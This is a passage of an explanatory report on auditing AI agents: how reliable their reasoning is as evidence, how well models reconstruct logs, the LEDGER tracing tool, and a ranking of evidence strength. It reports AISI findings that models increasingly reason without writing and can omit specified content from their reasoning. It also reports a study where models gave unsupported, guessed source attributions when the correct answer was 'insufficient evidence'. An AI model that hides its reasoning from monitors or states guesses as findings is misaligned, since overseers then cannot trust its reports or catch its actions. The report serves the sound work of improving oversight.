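Reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence than a later explanation, because it is part of the text from which the model produces the action. But this reasoning is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

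One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down its working. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

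OpenAI researchers expect the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that better initial training improves a model's ability to reason without writing, while later training can increase its control over what it writes. Developers may be able to counteract this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This helped in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. Deployers of proprietary models usually can't add this training themselves and depend on the provider to do it.

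Comparing $150 with a $100 limit takes far less thought than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a model can easily apply the refund rule without mentioning it in its reasoning. A missing mention is therefore weak evidence about whether the skill mattered. A sentence such as "This is above the $100 limit, so I need approval" is much more useful evidence, especially if the limit appears nowhere else in the context.

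### Reconstruction by another model

A reviewer with a long log may ask a language model to work out what happened. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 64 saved cases from a simulated banking agent. The agent had listed the IDs of the inputs behind each action. In one case, it paid a bill and cited "in-3". The log showed that the account number came from the bill, but only a separate table showed that "in-3" referred to that bill.

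The researchers asked two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, to identify the earlier record that the agent had cited as the source of a value. In 28 cases, nobody could establish the answer without the table, so the right response was to say that the evidence was insufficient.

| In the 28 cases | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers without the table | 26 | 21 |
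| Unsupported answers that were nevertheless correct | 22 | 12 |
| Correct, supported answers with the table | 24 | 21 |

A test that scored only correct answers would have given Sonnet credit for 22 guesses. Agreement between the models didn't rule out guessing either, since both gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 of the 64 cases. Both also made mistakes when they had the table. A simple program that matched values and looked up IDs gave the justified answer in every case, including when that answer was "insufficient evidence".

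For skills, the equivalent of the missing table is the link between a skill's name and its exact text. If a log contains only the name "refund", a model's report that the agent used version 2 may be right by luck. Logging a hash for each load lets a program look up the version instead. Even a correct link doesn't show that the agent relied on the skill, just as Yun and colleagues stress that a citation doesn't show that the agent relied on the source.

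Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a system that lets a reviewer trace an agent's claim back to the records behind it:

1. While the agent works, software copies its messages, tool calls and results into trace records without interpreting them.
2. A model groups these records into units of work, such as a command and its output, and identifies the files and charts involved.
3. It groups the units into phases, such as inspecting data or checking a result.
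4. It adds labelled links. For example, a script "produces" a chart, a test checks a change, and a chart "supports" a claim in the final report.

In one of two case studies, an agent added a function to a software library and reported a passing test run in its final message. A reviewer could see from the links that the first run had tested the main function, and that the agent had later added protection against missing data and tested it separately.

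The trace records are as reliable as the log, but a model creates everything above them and can omit or mislabel a link. Kim and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens and describe the result as an aid to auditing. The "supports" link concerns whether evidence justifies a claim, so if a skill loads before a refund, the closest label is "frames", which means a requirement set the context for later work. That label is the model's interpretation and doesn't show that the refund would have been different without the skill.

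### From weakest to strongest

The table gives a rough order, since a clear statement in the agent's reasoning can be worth more than a confusing pair of runs.

| Evidence | What a reviewer may conclude |
|---|---|
| A model's reconstruction without links to records | An explanation worth checking |
| The agent's account after the action | A hypothesis to test |
| A record that the instruction was in the context | The instruction could have influenced the action |
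| One pair of runs, with and without the instruction | The instruction may have made a difference |
| Earlier reasoning that applies the instruction | The instruction probably played a part |
| An unusual detail from the skill in the action itself | The skill almost certainly influenced that detail |
| Many runs from the same point that differ only in the instruction | How much the instruction changed the probability of the action |

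Links to records would move a reconstruction up to the level of the records themselves, but no further.

Even the strongest of these gives only a probability for a single action. At Company B, a reviewer could say that a validated claim had roughly a 70% chance of depending on the skill, if nothing else distinguished it from the others. Enforced rules allow a firmer conclusion. If a hook blocks a claim because validate.py hasn't passed it, the hook's code and log entry together show why the agent couldn't file it.
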